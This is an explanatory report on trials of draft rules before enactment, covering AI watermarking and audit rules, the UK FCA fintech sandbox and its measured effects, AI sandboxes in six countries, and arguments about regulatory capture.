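# Testing whether AI rules are technically implementable before they are enacted

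## What it means to test a rule before it becomes law

In lawmaking, a feasibility test is a trial of a draft rule on real systems to find out, before the rule binds anyone, whether firms can do what it requires. It tests a requirement, meaning one duty in the rule, such as "mark all generated images". Financial regulators have run related trials for about ten years, and governments have since extended them to age checks on websites and to artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these trials tested a firm's product rather than the rule.

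One possible rule would require every AI-written text to be detectable as such, which is close to a duty the EU has already enacted. Whether such a rule is implementable depends on whether firms can comply, whether a regulator can check that they do, and whether the rule serves its purpose.

A company that runs its own chatbot can watermark its text, which means adding a signal that software can detect and people usually cannot. At most points in a sentence, a language model has several plausible next words, and the company's software can tilt the choice among them in a secret pattern that a matching detector later picks up. If a company publishes its model for anyone to download, users run the software themselves and can switch the tilt off. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) called the ability to watermark AI output reliably "heavily disputed", particularly for text. Their law review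 article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, was written by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford.

The regulator, meanwhile, needs the detector, or the secret behind it, from every company, and needs to know how often each detector mistakes a person's own writing for a machine's. Guha and colleagues cite research that found detectors inaccurate and biased against non-native speakers of English when they look for AI style in general rather than a watermark.

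How well the requirement works depends on its purpose. A watermark may well help a school or a search engine identify large amounts of machine text that nobody has tried to disguise, but it does little against an organised disinformation campaign, because the people running it can reword the text with a second program or pick a model whose maker ignores the law.

The three answers often differ. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must record their results in a federal database. They can do so, and anyone can check whether they have. Yet a study cited by Guha and colleagues found almost 55% of a sample of trials in breach, and officials had been reluctant to impose penalties. Other duties fail at the checking stage. US federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessments ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks. Any developer can write an outline, but it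 is doubtful that developers can foresee the impacts, and officials have no good way to tell a sound forecast from a poor one. Both rules would have passed a test that covered only whether firms can comply.

### Trying out a product and trying out a rule

The best-known kind of trial is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets chosen firms try a product under supervision, often with some rules eased. On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed common principles for sandboxes. As The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), these cover conditions of entry, temporary exemptions, procedures for stopping failed experiments, and an exit strategy for putting the product on the market. Nearly all of these principles concern the product. The firm wants to know whether it may sell it, and the regulator keeps the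 rules as they are or relaxes a few during the trial.

A test of a rule applies the draft requirement to existing systems and treats the wording of the requirement, rather than the systems, as the part that may have to change. From outside, it can look the same as a test of whether a system complies, because both can involve the same company and officials in the same meetings.

A sandbox can also help authorities understand how rules may need review, which the European Commission lists as one of the benefits in the text on its proposal, available on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, goes further and reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Both depend on somebody recording what went wrong and sending it to the people who draft the law. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on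 how regulators learn under the EU AI Act, points out that when a small firm works out by itself what a legal requirement means for its system, the learning mostly stays inside the firm. A sandbox at least involves an official in that work. The principles agreed in December include guidance on collecting and analysing results, but they are a recommendation that member states don't have to follow.

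Policy prototyping comes closer to testing the rule. Organisers ask firms to apply a draft rule to their own systems and report what happened. One such exercise, on the Open Loop platform, involved more than fifty companies and, according to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, found problems with the clarity and feasibility of requirements on risk management, transparency and human oversight. Prototyping is good at finding wording that engineers interpret differently. It is less useful for learning whether a regulator could check compliance, since the firms report on themselves, and it provides almost no evidence of whether the rule would reduce harm, because nobody outside the firm feels the rule's effects.

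A pilot regime is a temporary set of rules, with an end date or a review, that a government adopts to see how they work. The Directorate-General for Research and Innovation's *Promoting policy experimentation in Europe* (2026), which is mainly about public spending on innovation, describes the same approach, in which an authority runs a small or temporary version of a policy, then scales it up or phases it out depending on the results. Firms in a pilot regime are actually subject to the rules, so the government can observe costs, evasion and side effects. But this is also the slowest and most expensive method, and firms that expect the rules to lapse may not invest in complying properly.

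Ordinary written consultation, in which a regulator publishes a draft and invites comments, is the least expensive way to test a rule. It quickly brings out ambiguities and objections, but a firm can claim that a duty is impossible, or easy, without having tried to comply.

Any method that relies on firms' cooperation can be distorted in two ways. The first is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, for example by dropping a safeguard because the companies in its trial found it expensive. Firms' influence can also start earlier, with the law itself. Guha and colleagues recount that Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for the New York City law that requires audits of such tools. The second distortion is a selection effect, in which participants already differed from others before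 the trial and people can mistake that difference for a result of the trial. When a presidential order told US agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, large agencies managed more easily than small ones, so a trial with only large agencies would have made the requirement look easy.

### When a test can come

A test can come at four moments, and each leaves less room for change than the one before.

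Before a bill exists, researchers can test only the technique a rule would rely on, because there is no wording to test yet. This stage can take decades. US airports and visa offices began collecting ten fingerprints from travellers in 2008, but the government had begun researching automated matching in 1967 and issuing technical standards in 1986.

Policy prototyping and trials of draft rules fit naturally between the draft and the final rule, when the wording exists but can still be changed. In one such trial, four UK firms tried out draft rules for stablecoins (digital tokens whose issuers promise a fixed value).

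Between a rule's enactment and the date it applies, legislators have settled the duty, but technical standards, guidance and often the starting date remain open. New York City's hiring law, for example, required bias audits without a settled method for them. The city planned to start enforcement in January 2023 but delayed it twice because so many people sent comments and asked what the audits had to contain. The final rule, in April 2023, specified the metrics, such as an "impact ratio" by sex and ethnicity, but Guha and colleagues report that disagreement continued. A handful of employers trying to carry out an audit from the draft text would probably have found the same gap a year or two sooner.

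Once the rule applies, the authority sees the whole industry instead of volunteers and can measure whether the harm has fallen. By then firms have already paid to comply, and a correction may need new legislation. The EU has already been through this once. In June 2026 the Council approved changes to the bloc's AI rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) treats the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and counts this as a source of instability, which is a fair objection from anyone who has to build a product to the current rules.

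Lawmakers who doubt that a requirement is feasible can also enact it anyway and add that firms must comply where technically feasible. The AI Act's marking duty contains such a clause, requiring providers' technical solutions to be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility is then decided during enforcement. The firm first decides what is feasible, using evidence that is mostly held inside the firm. A regulator who disagrees has to open a case and argue that a better method existed at the time and at a tolerable cost, and a court may then settle the matter for one company and one date. Such clauses have the advantage that the duty tightens as methods improve without anyone amending the law, but the legislature votes without knowing how much it is requiring.

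A vague deadline also prevents officials from testing a rule before it becomes law. After the Christchurch terrorist attack, Australia considered making social media companies act on violent material within one hour, and then passed a law that required them to remove it "expeditiously". Officials could have checked whether the platforms' systems could meet a one-hour deadline, but they can find out whether a removal was "expeditious" only by bringing a case.

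### Four kinds of AI rule and their limits

Guha and colleagues make the fullest case that AI rules need this kind of scrutiny, first in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (November 2023), and then in the final article (December 2024). They distinguish technical feasibility (whether agreed engineering solutions exist) from institutional feasibility (whether the government can develop a rule and put it into effect). A requirement can be technically infeasible because the technology does not exist, because experts disagree about what a goal such as fairness means, or because reaching one goal damages another. A duty to explain every AI decision faces all three problems. Explanation methods work poorly on the largest models, researchers dispute which methods count, and explainable systems may be less accurate.

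They then examine four kinds of rule that were popular in Washington at the time. Even disclosure, which looks like the lightest because firms collect the information, requires an agency to know what to ask for and to verify the answers. The agency may also ask for information that nobody can produce.

A rule requiring developers to register details of their models with the government needs a test for which models it covers. There is no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, and a model that falls below the line on the day of filing may cross it later, once users add tools or further training. A test based on size or computing power is easy to apply but goes out of date as small models improve. The number of models is also a problem, since the sharing platform Hugging Face alone hosted over 120,000 at one count.

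Licensing requires a firm to get permission before it builds or releases a model, so the safety standard must exist in advance. Engineers can design crash tests because they know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use for a test to imitate. Models are also updated often, so regulators would have to decide when a changed model needs a new licence. Licensing can still work where the use is narrow. According to the article, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024.

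Auditing suffers from missing standards and from auditors who depend on the companies they examine. The evidence here is stronger because some of it comes from experiments. Environmental auditors reported more truthfully when government funds paid them than when the audited company did. In another study, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. These experiments tested institutional arrangements directly, as a feasibility test of an AI audit rule would have to. The rest of the case is mostly reasoning from the technical literature and other industries, which identifies where a rule is likely to fail, but no firm or agency had tried the AI rules in question.

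*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, builds on Guha and colleagues' argument and warns that gaps in technical tools and government expertise could make regulation counterproductive. Guha and colleagues recommend creating reporting systems for AI incidents, overseeing outside auditors, avoiding a single AI super-regulator, and being cautious about assuming that broad principles translate easily into practice. They do not recommend trials of draft rules, although trials would supply some of the information they say is missing.

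Parts of the article are now out of date. It doubted that language models added much to the risk of biological weapons, and a 2023 comparison in its appendix found a chatbot's answers similar to Wikipedia's. In September 2026, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog cited a statement by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, that it had stopped AI potentially developing bioweapons, so the 2023 comparison is no longer a good argument that rules on models miss the danger.

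According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for leading developers to share models with federal evaluators and expressly ruled out reading the order as mandatory licensing. This weakens the objection to licensing that no agency could examine AI systems, though the evaluators see only what companies choose to share.

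Disclosure and registration are no longer just proposals. The EU AI Act, which was still a bill when the argument first appeared, is now law. California has enacted transparency requirements for developers of the most advanced models. In September 2026 Stanford HAI published recommendations by Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan on how the state's technology department should implement them, written for a series of workshops held after the statute passed.

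## The UK's financial sandbox: who took part and how the firms fared

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates most UK financial firms, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2016. It aimed the scheme at fintech firms, which use new technology to provide financial services. Many of these are start-ups with products that existing rules do not clearly cover. Other countries quickly copied the idea, and *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. The UK's had the most participants, which makes it the best place to look for effects.

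### From application to exit

A UK firm normally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can sell insurance or give investment advice. The sandbox lets a start-up try its product with a limited number of real customers to find out whether it works and which rules apply to it. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the procedure, which takes about a year if each stage takes its usual time.

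The firm applies through an online form, describing the product, how customers would benefit, why the firm needs the regulator's help and how it would run the test. Within two or three weeks, FCA staff decide whether the application meets the criteria. If it doesn't, they close it without detailed feedback, and the firm cannot appeal. Applications that pass go to a panel of senior officials, who usually decide within 8 to 12 weeks.

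An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to settle the test plan and the safeguards for customers. An unlicensed firm whose test involves regulated business applies separately for restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. The FCA's other tools include waivers of particular rules and letters promising no enforcement action.

The live test normally lasts around six months, and the firm then has three months to send the FCA a final report on the results. A firm that wants to carry on applies to have the restrictions lifted, and becomes fully authorised if the FCA agrees. Other firms drop or rework the product.

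The FCA's public list, *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms*, shows how varied the participants were. FloodFlash offered flood insurance that pays an agreed sum as soon as a sensor detects water above a certain depth. ProxyAddress gave homeless people a stand-in address so they could open a bank account. Most participants were small, but Lloyds, HSBC and Barclays also took part.

### How many firms applied and got in

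Until 2021 the FCA took firms in batches, which it called cohorts. It began accepting applications all year round on 2 August 2021, according to *FCA regulatory sandbox* (Weatherill and Lovegrove, 2021). The FCA (2026) gave figures for the whole decade in answer to a freedom-of-information request. The last column here is acceptances divided by applications.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
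|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, July 2016 to June 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the seventh cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table omits January to March 2024 because the FCA counted those months only within a financial year that overlaps with 2023. Some recent applicants may still be waiting for a decision, so figures in the last row could rise.

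The figure of 2 acceptances out of 77 is probably too low, which would exaggerate the apparent collapse. The FCA calculated some of its figures by subtracting one published total from another, and 2 is the difference between a total of 168 at the end of 2022 and the 166 firms in the cohorts. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2022) gives 13 acceptances from 48 applications since August 2021. Financial Planning Today's *600 firms use FCA's regulatory sandbox* reports 20 firms accepted from 94 applications, when total applications had just passed 600, which happened in 2023 by the FCA's own totals. The published totals may lag because the FCA lists firms only once they begin testing.

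By those other counts, the FCA still accepted 21% to 27% of applicants after the change, down from a third before it. This smaller fall began before the change, with the acceptance rate dropping from 42% in the fourth cohort (2018) to 22% in the seventh. Applications also fell, from 99 in the 2019 cohort to about 50 a year in 2023 and 2024.

The entry criteria explain part of this. According to the FCA's *DI-M02*, a set of figures on refusals across its innovation services, it declined 71% of the applications it assessed in 2023/24. Of the declined applications, 70% did not show a need for the regulator's help, and 48% did not show that the product was new. Products stop qualifying as they become common, and the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which covers 2025, lists "buy now, pay later" credit and peer-to-peer lending among the business models it often rejects for this reason. A sandbox that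 settles how the rules apply to a new product therefore reduces the number of future applicants who qualify.

Some firms only need a question answered. The FCA's separate advice service, Innovation Pathways, involves no live test and received 2,000 applications up to the end of 2023, more than three times as many as the sandbox.

Sandbox applications rose by 173% in 2025/26. The FCA's *Theme 4* suggests that more firms may be ready for live testing, and that digital-asset firms may have wanted support before September 2026, when the FCA was to start taking applications under its new cryptoasset regime. The new regime probably mattered more. The FCA's *DI-M01*, which breaks applications down by sector, shows that payments and digital assets made up 25% of sandbox applications in 2024/25 and 41% a year later. Applications in this category rose from about 13 to about 58, which is about half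 of the total increase, although the category also includes ordinary payment companies.

The number of firms accepted hardly changed, from 16 to 14. The FCA gave priority to firms that could apply for authorisation within three months and sent some others to different services. Each accepted firm takes up a case officer's time, so the number of places probably depends more on staff than on demand. The four firms that tried out draft stablecoin rules entered as a group in 2026.

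Not every accepted firm tests its product. Of the 24 firms accepted into the first cohort, 18 were about to begin testing when the FCA published their names, and the other six had to wait for the next round, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*. In the second cohort, 77% moved on towards testing, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Issues Sandbox Report Outlining Firms' Progress*. Later figures for some sectors are much lower. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report, which has data up to 2023, 44% of accepted wholesale firms (those that don't deal directly with retail customers) tested their product. In fund tokenisation, which records shares in an investment fund as digital tokens, only 25% did. Based on the report's rounded totals, that is about 12 of 28 wholesale firms and four of 16 or 17 tokenisation firms. The acceptance figures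 therefore overstate how much testing took place, and a regulator learns little about a rule from a firm that never tests with customers.

### Whether participants raised more money

The FCA's anniversary report also says that sandbox firms are 50% more likely than their peers to raise funding and raise 15% more on average. Both figures match the findings of Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). Three of the four economists worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their working paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), explains the design in detail.

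The study started with the 118 firms that the FCA accepted in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019, and looked them up in a database of investment deals. It excluded large or listed companies and firms with missing data, then followed the remaining 56 quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

The firms entered at different dates, so in any quarter some had already joined while others had yet to. The economists compared the two groups. In simplified form, their model is

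log(1 + money raised by firm *f* in quarter *t*) = β × (1 if *f* has entered by *t*, otherwise 0) + θ*f* + τ*t* + error

Here θ*f* is a firm's usual level of fundraising, so each firm is compared with itself, and τ*t* captures whatever affected all firms in that quarter, such as a boom in fintech investment. The main estimate, β, is the change in fundraising after a firm enters the sandbox.

The economists estimated the increase in funding at about 15%, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, which is about 50% of the 6.1% average. The 50% figure is easier to interpret than the 15% because firms raised nothing in most quarters. When data contain many zeros, adding 1 before taking a logarithm makes the percentage depend partly on whether amounts are counted in dollars or in millions. Models designed for data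 with many zeros gave similar results, which lends the findings some support.

A separate comparison matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintech firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The gain in this comparison was 15.1%.

The increase came quickly, peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. Younger and smaller firms gained most. Participants also attracted new investors, many of them American, who would have found it harder to judge a small British company themselves. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, perhaps because they needed a case officer's guidance less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance certifies a firm's quality and reduces the cost of understanding the rules. The 2024 version also reports that entry improved survival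 rates and increased patenting.

### Could the FCA simply have picked better firms?

A selection effect could produce much of the gap between sandbox firms and outsiders. Suppose there are 100 start-ups of the same age in the same industry. Half are strong and have a 9% chance of raising money in any quarter, and half are weak, with a 3% chance. The FCA's panel reads their plans, interviews some of them and picks 20, of which 16 are strong. Those 20 will raise money in 7.8% of quarters, and the 80 outsiders in about 5.6%. The sandbox firms are 40% more likely to raise money even though the sandbox had no effect. Matching on age and industry would not remove this gap, because the firms are already the same in both respects.

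Staggered entry handles this part of the problem quite well. Firms that enter later have also passed the panel, so they should include a similar share of strong firms. If entry had no effect, a 2016 entrant and a firm due to enter in 2019 would raise money equally often in 2017. The term for each firm's usual level also removes any constant difference in quality between firms.

Comparing earlier entrants with later ones does not remove differences in timing. A start-up tends to apply when its product is nearly ready, and the FCA turns away firms that are not ready. Investors may also become interested at that point, so funding could jump after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues checked for this and found that firms about to enter were not already raising more than later entrants, and that the date of entry had little to do with firms' characteristics. This rules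 out a gradual build-up in funding before entry, but it would miss a sudden burst of investor interest once the product was ready.

The comparison group also shrinks with each cohort, and after April 2019 no later entrants remained in the data. Survival is even harder to study this way, because a firm that entered in 2019 must have survived until then. Firms outside the sandbox are the more natural comparison for survival, but using them brings back the selection problem.

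Even if acceptance into the sandbox helps firms raise money, some of that money might otherwise have gone to firms that the FCA rejected, because investors may use the FCA's approval to choose between similar start-ups. The economists assume that participants are too small to draw much capital away from other firms, which is reasonable for the market as a whole but less so for close competitors.

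### A less favourable result

Hellmann and colleagues, at Oxford's business school, studied the same five cohorts. They asked separately whether participants do better than outsiders and whether participants do better after entry than before, two questions that the headline figures combine. They paired each participant with a high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. Participants looked stronger, with an average of 22 employees against 11 for the outsiders, and they raised money in 17.4% of quarters, against 12.8%.

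Firms did not clearly get better at raising money after joining the sandbox. They had raised money in 19.6% of quarters before joining and in 16.2% afterwards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly screens firms and does little to speed up their growth.

They also repeated Cornelli and colleagues' comparison of earlier and later entrants, and again found no significant gain in fundraising, but weak evidence of growth in staff. Their samples are small, however, with 46 participants in the data on company accounts and 38 in the main fundraising data. The staggered estimate is a gain of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of raising money, with a margin of error from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9. Cornelli and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 points is well inside that range, so the two studies conflict less than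 their summaries suggest.

The models also differ. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and its chief executive's sex. Hellmann and colleagues only adjust for age and location, and they adjust for each industry's usual level instead of each firm's. The FCA probably chooses better firms than average, and its approval probably brings some investment forward by a year or two. The effect on investment timing is less certain because only one team has found it.

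Hellmann and colleagues found more encouraging results for firms outside the sandbox. When one more firm from an industry entered the sandbox, the number of new high-growth start-ups in that industry was about 9% higher two quarters later and about 6% higher after three. Other firms in the industry also raised money slightly more often a year later. One possible reason is imitation. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment.

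This evidence is suggestive at best. It covers only 23 industries, and most of the quarters the researchers checked show no significant change. New firms did not start arriving before the sandbox entrants did. This counts against the idea that the FCA was merely following a boom, but some industries may have been about to grow anyway.

### How many are still in business

In November 2026 the FCA (2026) published a preliminary finding that around 71% of sandbox participants were still active that September. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed* reported an earlier count, in which 22% of the 108 firms in the first six cohorts had closed, including nine of the 24 in the second cohort.

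It is hard to tell whether 71% is good without a comparison. About 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old, and many start-ups of that age fail whatever a regulator does. The figure also combines firms that joined in 2016, and have had ten years to fail, with firms that joined a few months ago, and it includes large banks that were never likely to disappear. A firm can also stay in business for years after abandoning the idea it tested, and the FCA is still working out whether the original products survive.

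The most useful comparison would be between the accepted firms and those that applied and narrowly missed out, followed for the same number of years. The rejected firms also had a product ready and reached the panel, so they resemble the accepted firms more closely than start-ups from a commercial database do. The FCA has records of every application and could make this comparison itself or let researchers do it.

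Even that study would measure only how the firms fared. If a rule made every automated financial adviser send customers a warning that nobody reads, a firm could follow it throughout its test, raise £2 million and still be trading in 2026, and it would count as a success in every figure above. Another firm's test might expose a serious fault in a rule before the firm closed because customers didn't want its product. Evidence about the rules is more likely to be in the firms' final reports and in what case officers noticed. The FCA promises not to share firms' information outside the organisation without their consent, unless the law requires it, and critics doubt that regulators have learned much from such material.

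## What regulators learned from sandboxes, and whether firms captured them

Most regulators that opened a sandbox wanted to understand an industry that was changing faster than their rules. In early 2019 the World Bank and CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, asked 62 financial regulators about their sandboxes and similar schemes. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* (2019) reports that, of the regulators that replied early, 92% gave the growth of fintech as a main reason for starting one and 80% wanted to learn about new products.

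### What regulators reported

CGAP-World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) gives the full results, which cover 31 replies from 28 countries. Of the 24 regulators that answered a question about rule changes, 11 had changed rules because of a sandbox, an accelerator or an innovation hub. Accelerators coach start-ups, and innovation hubs answer firms' questions without running a live test, so fewer than 11 may have changed a rule because of a sandbox.

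The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), a review of fintech sandboxes, gives a slightly higher figure. About 50% of regulators reported that live tests had led to a change in regulation, 36% that the firm had received a licence, and 7% that the firm had changed its business model. These percentages would be consistent with 14 replies, in which case the 50% would be seven regulators. About 85% of regulators also thought their sandbox had helped them judge whether their legal framework was suitable, though they were assessing a project they had chosen and paid for.

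CGAP compared the regulators' answers with public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence of formal changes to rules. It said that some effects might be informal, such as a new reading of an existing rule, or might take longer to appear. Neither CGAP nor the World Bank gave a total for the legal changes that began in a sandbox.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. Malaysian banks had traditionally checked new customers' identity in person. The central bank opened a special sandbox track for remote checks, and two fintech firms and seven banks took part. MoneyMatch, a money-transfer company, verified its clients by video call and facial-recognition software, and left the sandbox with approval in June 2019. Six months later the central bank published draft rules on remote identification. In Thailand, eight financial institutions began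 testing a standard QR code for payments in 2017, and the central bank developed common standards with the industry. More than 3.7 million merchants were accepting the codes by about 2020, although this also depended on an existing national payment system.

Before any firm entered the sandbox, the regulator in each country knew which rule or standard it wanted to examine. CGAP recommends this approach of building a sandbox around one regulatory barrier. A general sandbox takes whatever products firms bring, so officials may finish a year of tests without evidence on any particular rule.

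Even in the successful cases, it is hard to tell how much the live test contributed. Policymakers interviewed by the World Bank often credited their conversations with firms. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* (2019) gives the Malaysian rules as an example of testing that may inform a change without starting it.

All these figures date from a time when most sandboxes were less than four years old. Markellos and colleagues mapped 199 sandboxes in 92 countries in 2024, including schemes for energy, telecoms and AI, compared with the 73 that the World Bank reviewed. But nobody seems to have asked regulators again, on a similar scale, which rules they changed because of their sandboxes.

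### What passed between the FCA and the firms

Surveys record what agencies think they learned. Lauren Fahy, then a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University, studied how information moved inside the UK sandbox. For *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation* (2022), she analysed every FCA publication that mentioned the sandbox, collected questionnaires from 36 fintech firms and interviewed managers at 21, of which 15 had taken part in the sandbox.

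Most of the useful exchange happened before the live test. Firms explained their technology to officials at length and then wrote the test plan, often including a list of risks and how they would handle them. The FCA sets broad principles and expects firms to work out how to meet them, so officials gave general guidance and informal hints but seldom a definite answer. The firm proposed what compliance would look like, and the FCA reacted. The two sides were supposed to have settled the legal questions before real customers were involved. A live test could show whether the product worked and customers wanted it, but it was a poor way to learn about the rules.

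What the firms learned is easier to see. Several arrived with complicated products and redesigned them after finding out which requirements they would trigger. One founder had put the product in the wrong legal category in the application and believed the FCA would have refused to consider it for that reason.

Several firms said their tests had shaped the FCA's position on a technology, and FCA papers on cryptoassets and distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains) suggest the same. Fahy calls such cases pseudo-experiments and worries that officials may infer too much from them. The FCA never planned to compare one rule with another, and the firms were not a representative sample. A few successful tests could still influence a policy for a whole industry.

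Some of the problems firms reported to officials went unresolved. Several firms complained that they had to give customers all their documents on paper, which stopped them from testing fully digital services. Fahy attributes this to the habits of established companies rather than the law, and found the FCA apparently unwilling to challenge it. A feasibility test should catch this kind of problem, but this only helps if somebody is responsible for acting on it.

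Firms mostly joined for practical reasons. Thirteen of the 21 interviewees wanted a quicker or easier route to market, and the same number wanted to be sure they were following the law. Ten hoped that acceptance would improve their reputation. Only two mentioned helping to inform FCA policy, and none admitted wanting rules that suited their own interests. In the questionnaire, however, about a third wanted to help the FCA improve the regulation of products like theirs. Their motive could be public spirit or lobbying, and firms may not always distinguish between the two.

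Fahy's evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized firms that chose to reply, out of more than 500 she approached. It is better evidence of what happened in the meetings than of what officials concluded from them.

### AI sandboxes designed for learning

Some governments without a comprehensive AI law have planned or opened sandboxes to help decide what rules they need. Colombia, Brazil, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand all present learning as a central aim, and their designs include several features that the early fintech schemes often lacked.

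One feature is a fixed reporting duty. Thailand's plans specify what information participants must give the regulator, and Brazil's include working groups that meet throughout the trial. Nearly all six provide for a final report that others could use. Another feature is room to try a different reading of the rules. Authorities in Colombia and Brazil rely on their existing power to interpret the law, so they can start without new legislation. Mexico and Rwanda expect the government to set out the terms first, which takes longer but gives firms and officials stronger legal protection.

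Colombia has the clearest result. Its sandbox tested "privacy by design", which means building data protection into a system from the start. The sandbox contributed to the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI, issued in 2024, which include duties on anonymising data and documenting system design.

The other evidence mostly shows which features officials expected to help. It is too early to say which ones did, because some of the six sandboxes had yet to begin and, as of 2025, none appeared to have published its final report. None of them applied two versions of a rule to similar firms to compare the outcomes. Disclosure is likely to be difficult. Brazil's data protection authority wants to see how participants' algorithms work, but accepts that trade secrets often prevent firms from showing it.

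### Allen's case against sandboxes

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, argues that regulators have learned too little from a decade of fintech sandboxes to justify easing rules for the firms in them. Allen bases this on who takes part, how little agencies share, what the schemes cost, and how close officials get to the firms.

She argues that participants are unrepresentative because they volunteer. A firm that designed its product to comply with existing law has no reason to apply, and a firm that claims the law does not cover it will not apply either. The regulator then picks among the rest, often without clear criteria. Fahy found in interviews that the FCA turned away some firms because they could not yet explain the legal issues their product raised or pay for advice about them. These may be the firms that find a rule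 hardest to follow.

Volunteers can reveal that a problem exists, but a regulator needs a proper sample to find out how common it is. Suppose ten lenders try out a draft duty and one finds that it requires data that privacy law forbids any lender to hold. The regulator has found a fault in the draft, however unusual the ten lenders are. But if three of the ten find the duty too expensive, the regulator cannot conclude that 30% of the industry would. Allen accepts that knowledge from a skewed group may be valuable, but doubts that a sandbox is the best way to get it.

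She also expects agencies to keep lessons to themselves, because officials who want "their" firms to succeed may be reluctant to discuss a trial with regulators supervising a competitor. Her main example of failed cooperation is a scheme for testing products in several countries at once, run by an international network of financial regulators. It received 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test. These low numbers probably reflect the difficulty of meeting several countries' entry criteria more than secrecy. The UK evidence is more direct, since a firm that fails at any stage there has no duty to explain publicly what went wrong, so other firms can repeat the mistake and foreign regulators cannot learn from it.

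Regulators could publish what they learned about a rule without revealing much about a product. The FCA, for example, could have reported that firms kept running into demands for paper documents without naming any of them. Confidentiality is therefore a weaker reason for withholding findings about rules than for withholding details about firms.

Allen cites a 2019 study for the UN's advocate for inclusive finance, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The CGAP and World Bank survey found that sandboxes had between one and 25 full-time staff and budgets from $25,000 to more than $1 million. Some agencies left salaries out of their figures, so the true range is uncertain. The agencies that spent the most also accepted the most applications, which suggests that regulators will learn little from a cheap sandbox.

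A sandbox that costs more than expected could still be worthwhile if its lessons are good and regulators have no cheaper way to learn them, but they often do. Across 20 regulators that answered, innovation hubs had accepted 1,390 applications and sandboxes 200. The Monetary Authority of Singapore gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of applicants either withdrew or turned out not to need a test. Germany's financial supervisors decided against a sandbox, partly because they feared conflicts of interest, and hold open consultation days instead. Talking to fintech firms still led them to adjust their guidance, for example on the qualifications that company directors need.

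Morocco's central bank also considered a sandbox but dropped the idea because most of the products that firms proposed fitted existing rules and the others needed a change in the banking law. A firm whose product needed that change could have passed its test and still been unable to trade for years. A regulator can waive its own rules for a trial, but it usually cannot suspend a statute, so the faults that only a legislature can correct are the hardest to test.

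### How close contact could lead to capture

Allen's most serious charge is that sandboxes make regulatory capture more likely. Even without bribery, officials who get most of their information from an industry may come to see its problems as the industry does. She calls this cognitive capture. The risk is greater when the technology is complex and the agency has few experts of its own. A sandbox adds pressure because the agency has chosen the firm and looks bad if it fails, so the regulator may become a "cheerleader".

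Her strongest evidence is from Canada, where the legal scholar Doug Sarro studied the sandbox that securities regulators used for crypto trading platforms. Regulators kept supervising the platforms under sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had formally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or when customers had already suffered enough harm to attract public attention. Sarro thinks this gives some support to the worry that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. But regulators without a sandbox are often slow to react too, so his findings may partly reflect a lack of expertise.

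The UK evidence is mixed. FCA staff sometimes vouched for participants and introduced them to potential partners. After one manager took a hesitant insurer to meet the FCA, the insurer was ready to go ahead. Acceptance into the sandbox was sometimes enough to convince investors or banks that a product was safe, before any test had begun. Fahy connects this with "riskwashing", in which a superficial check makes a product look less risky than it is.

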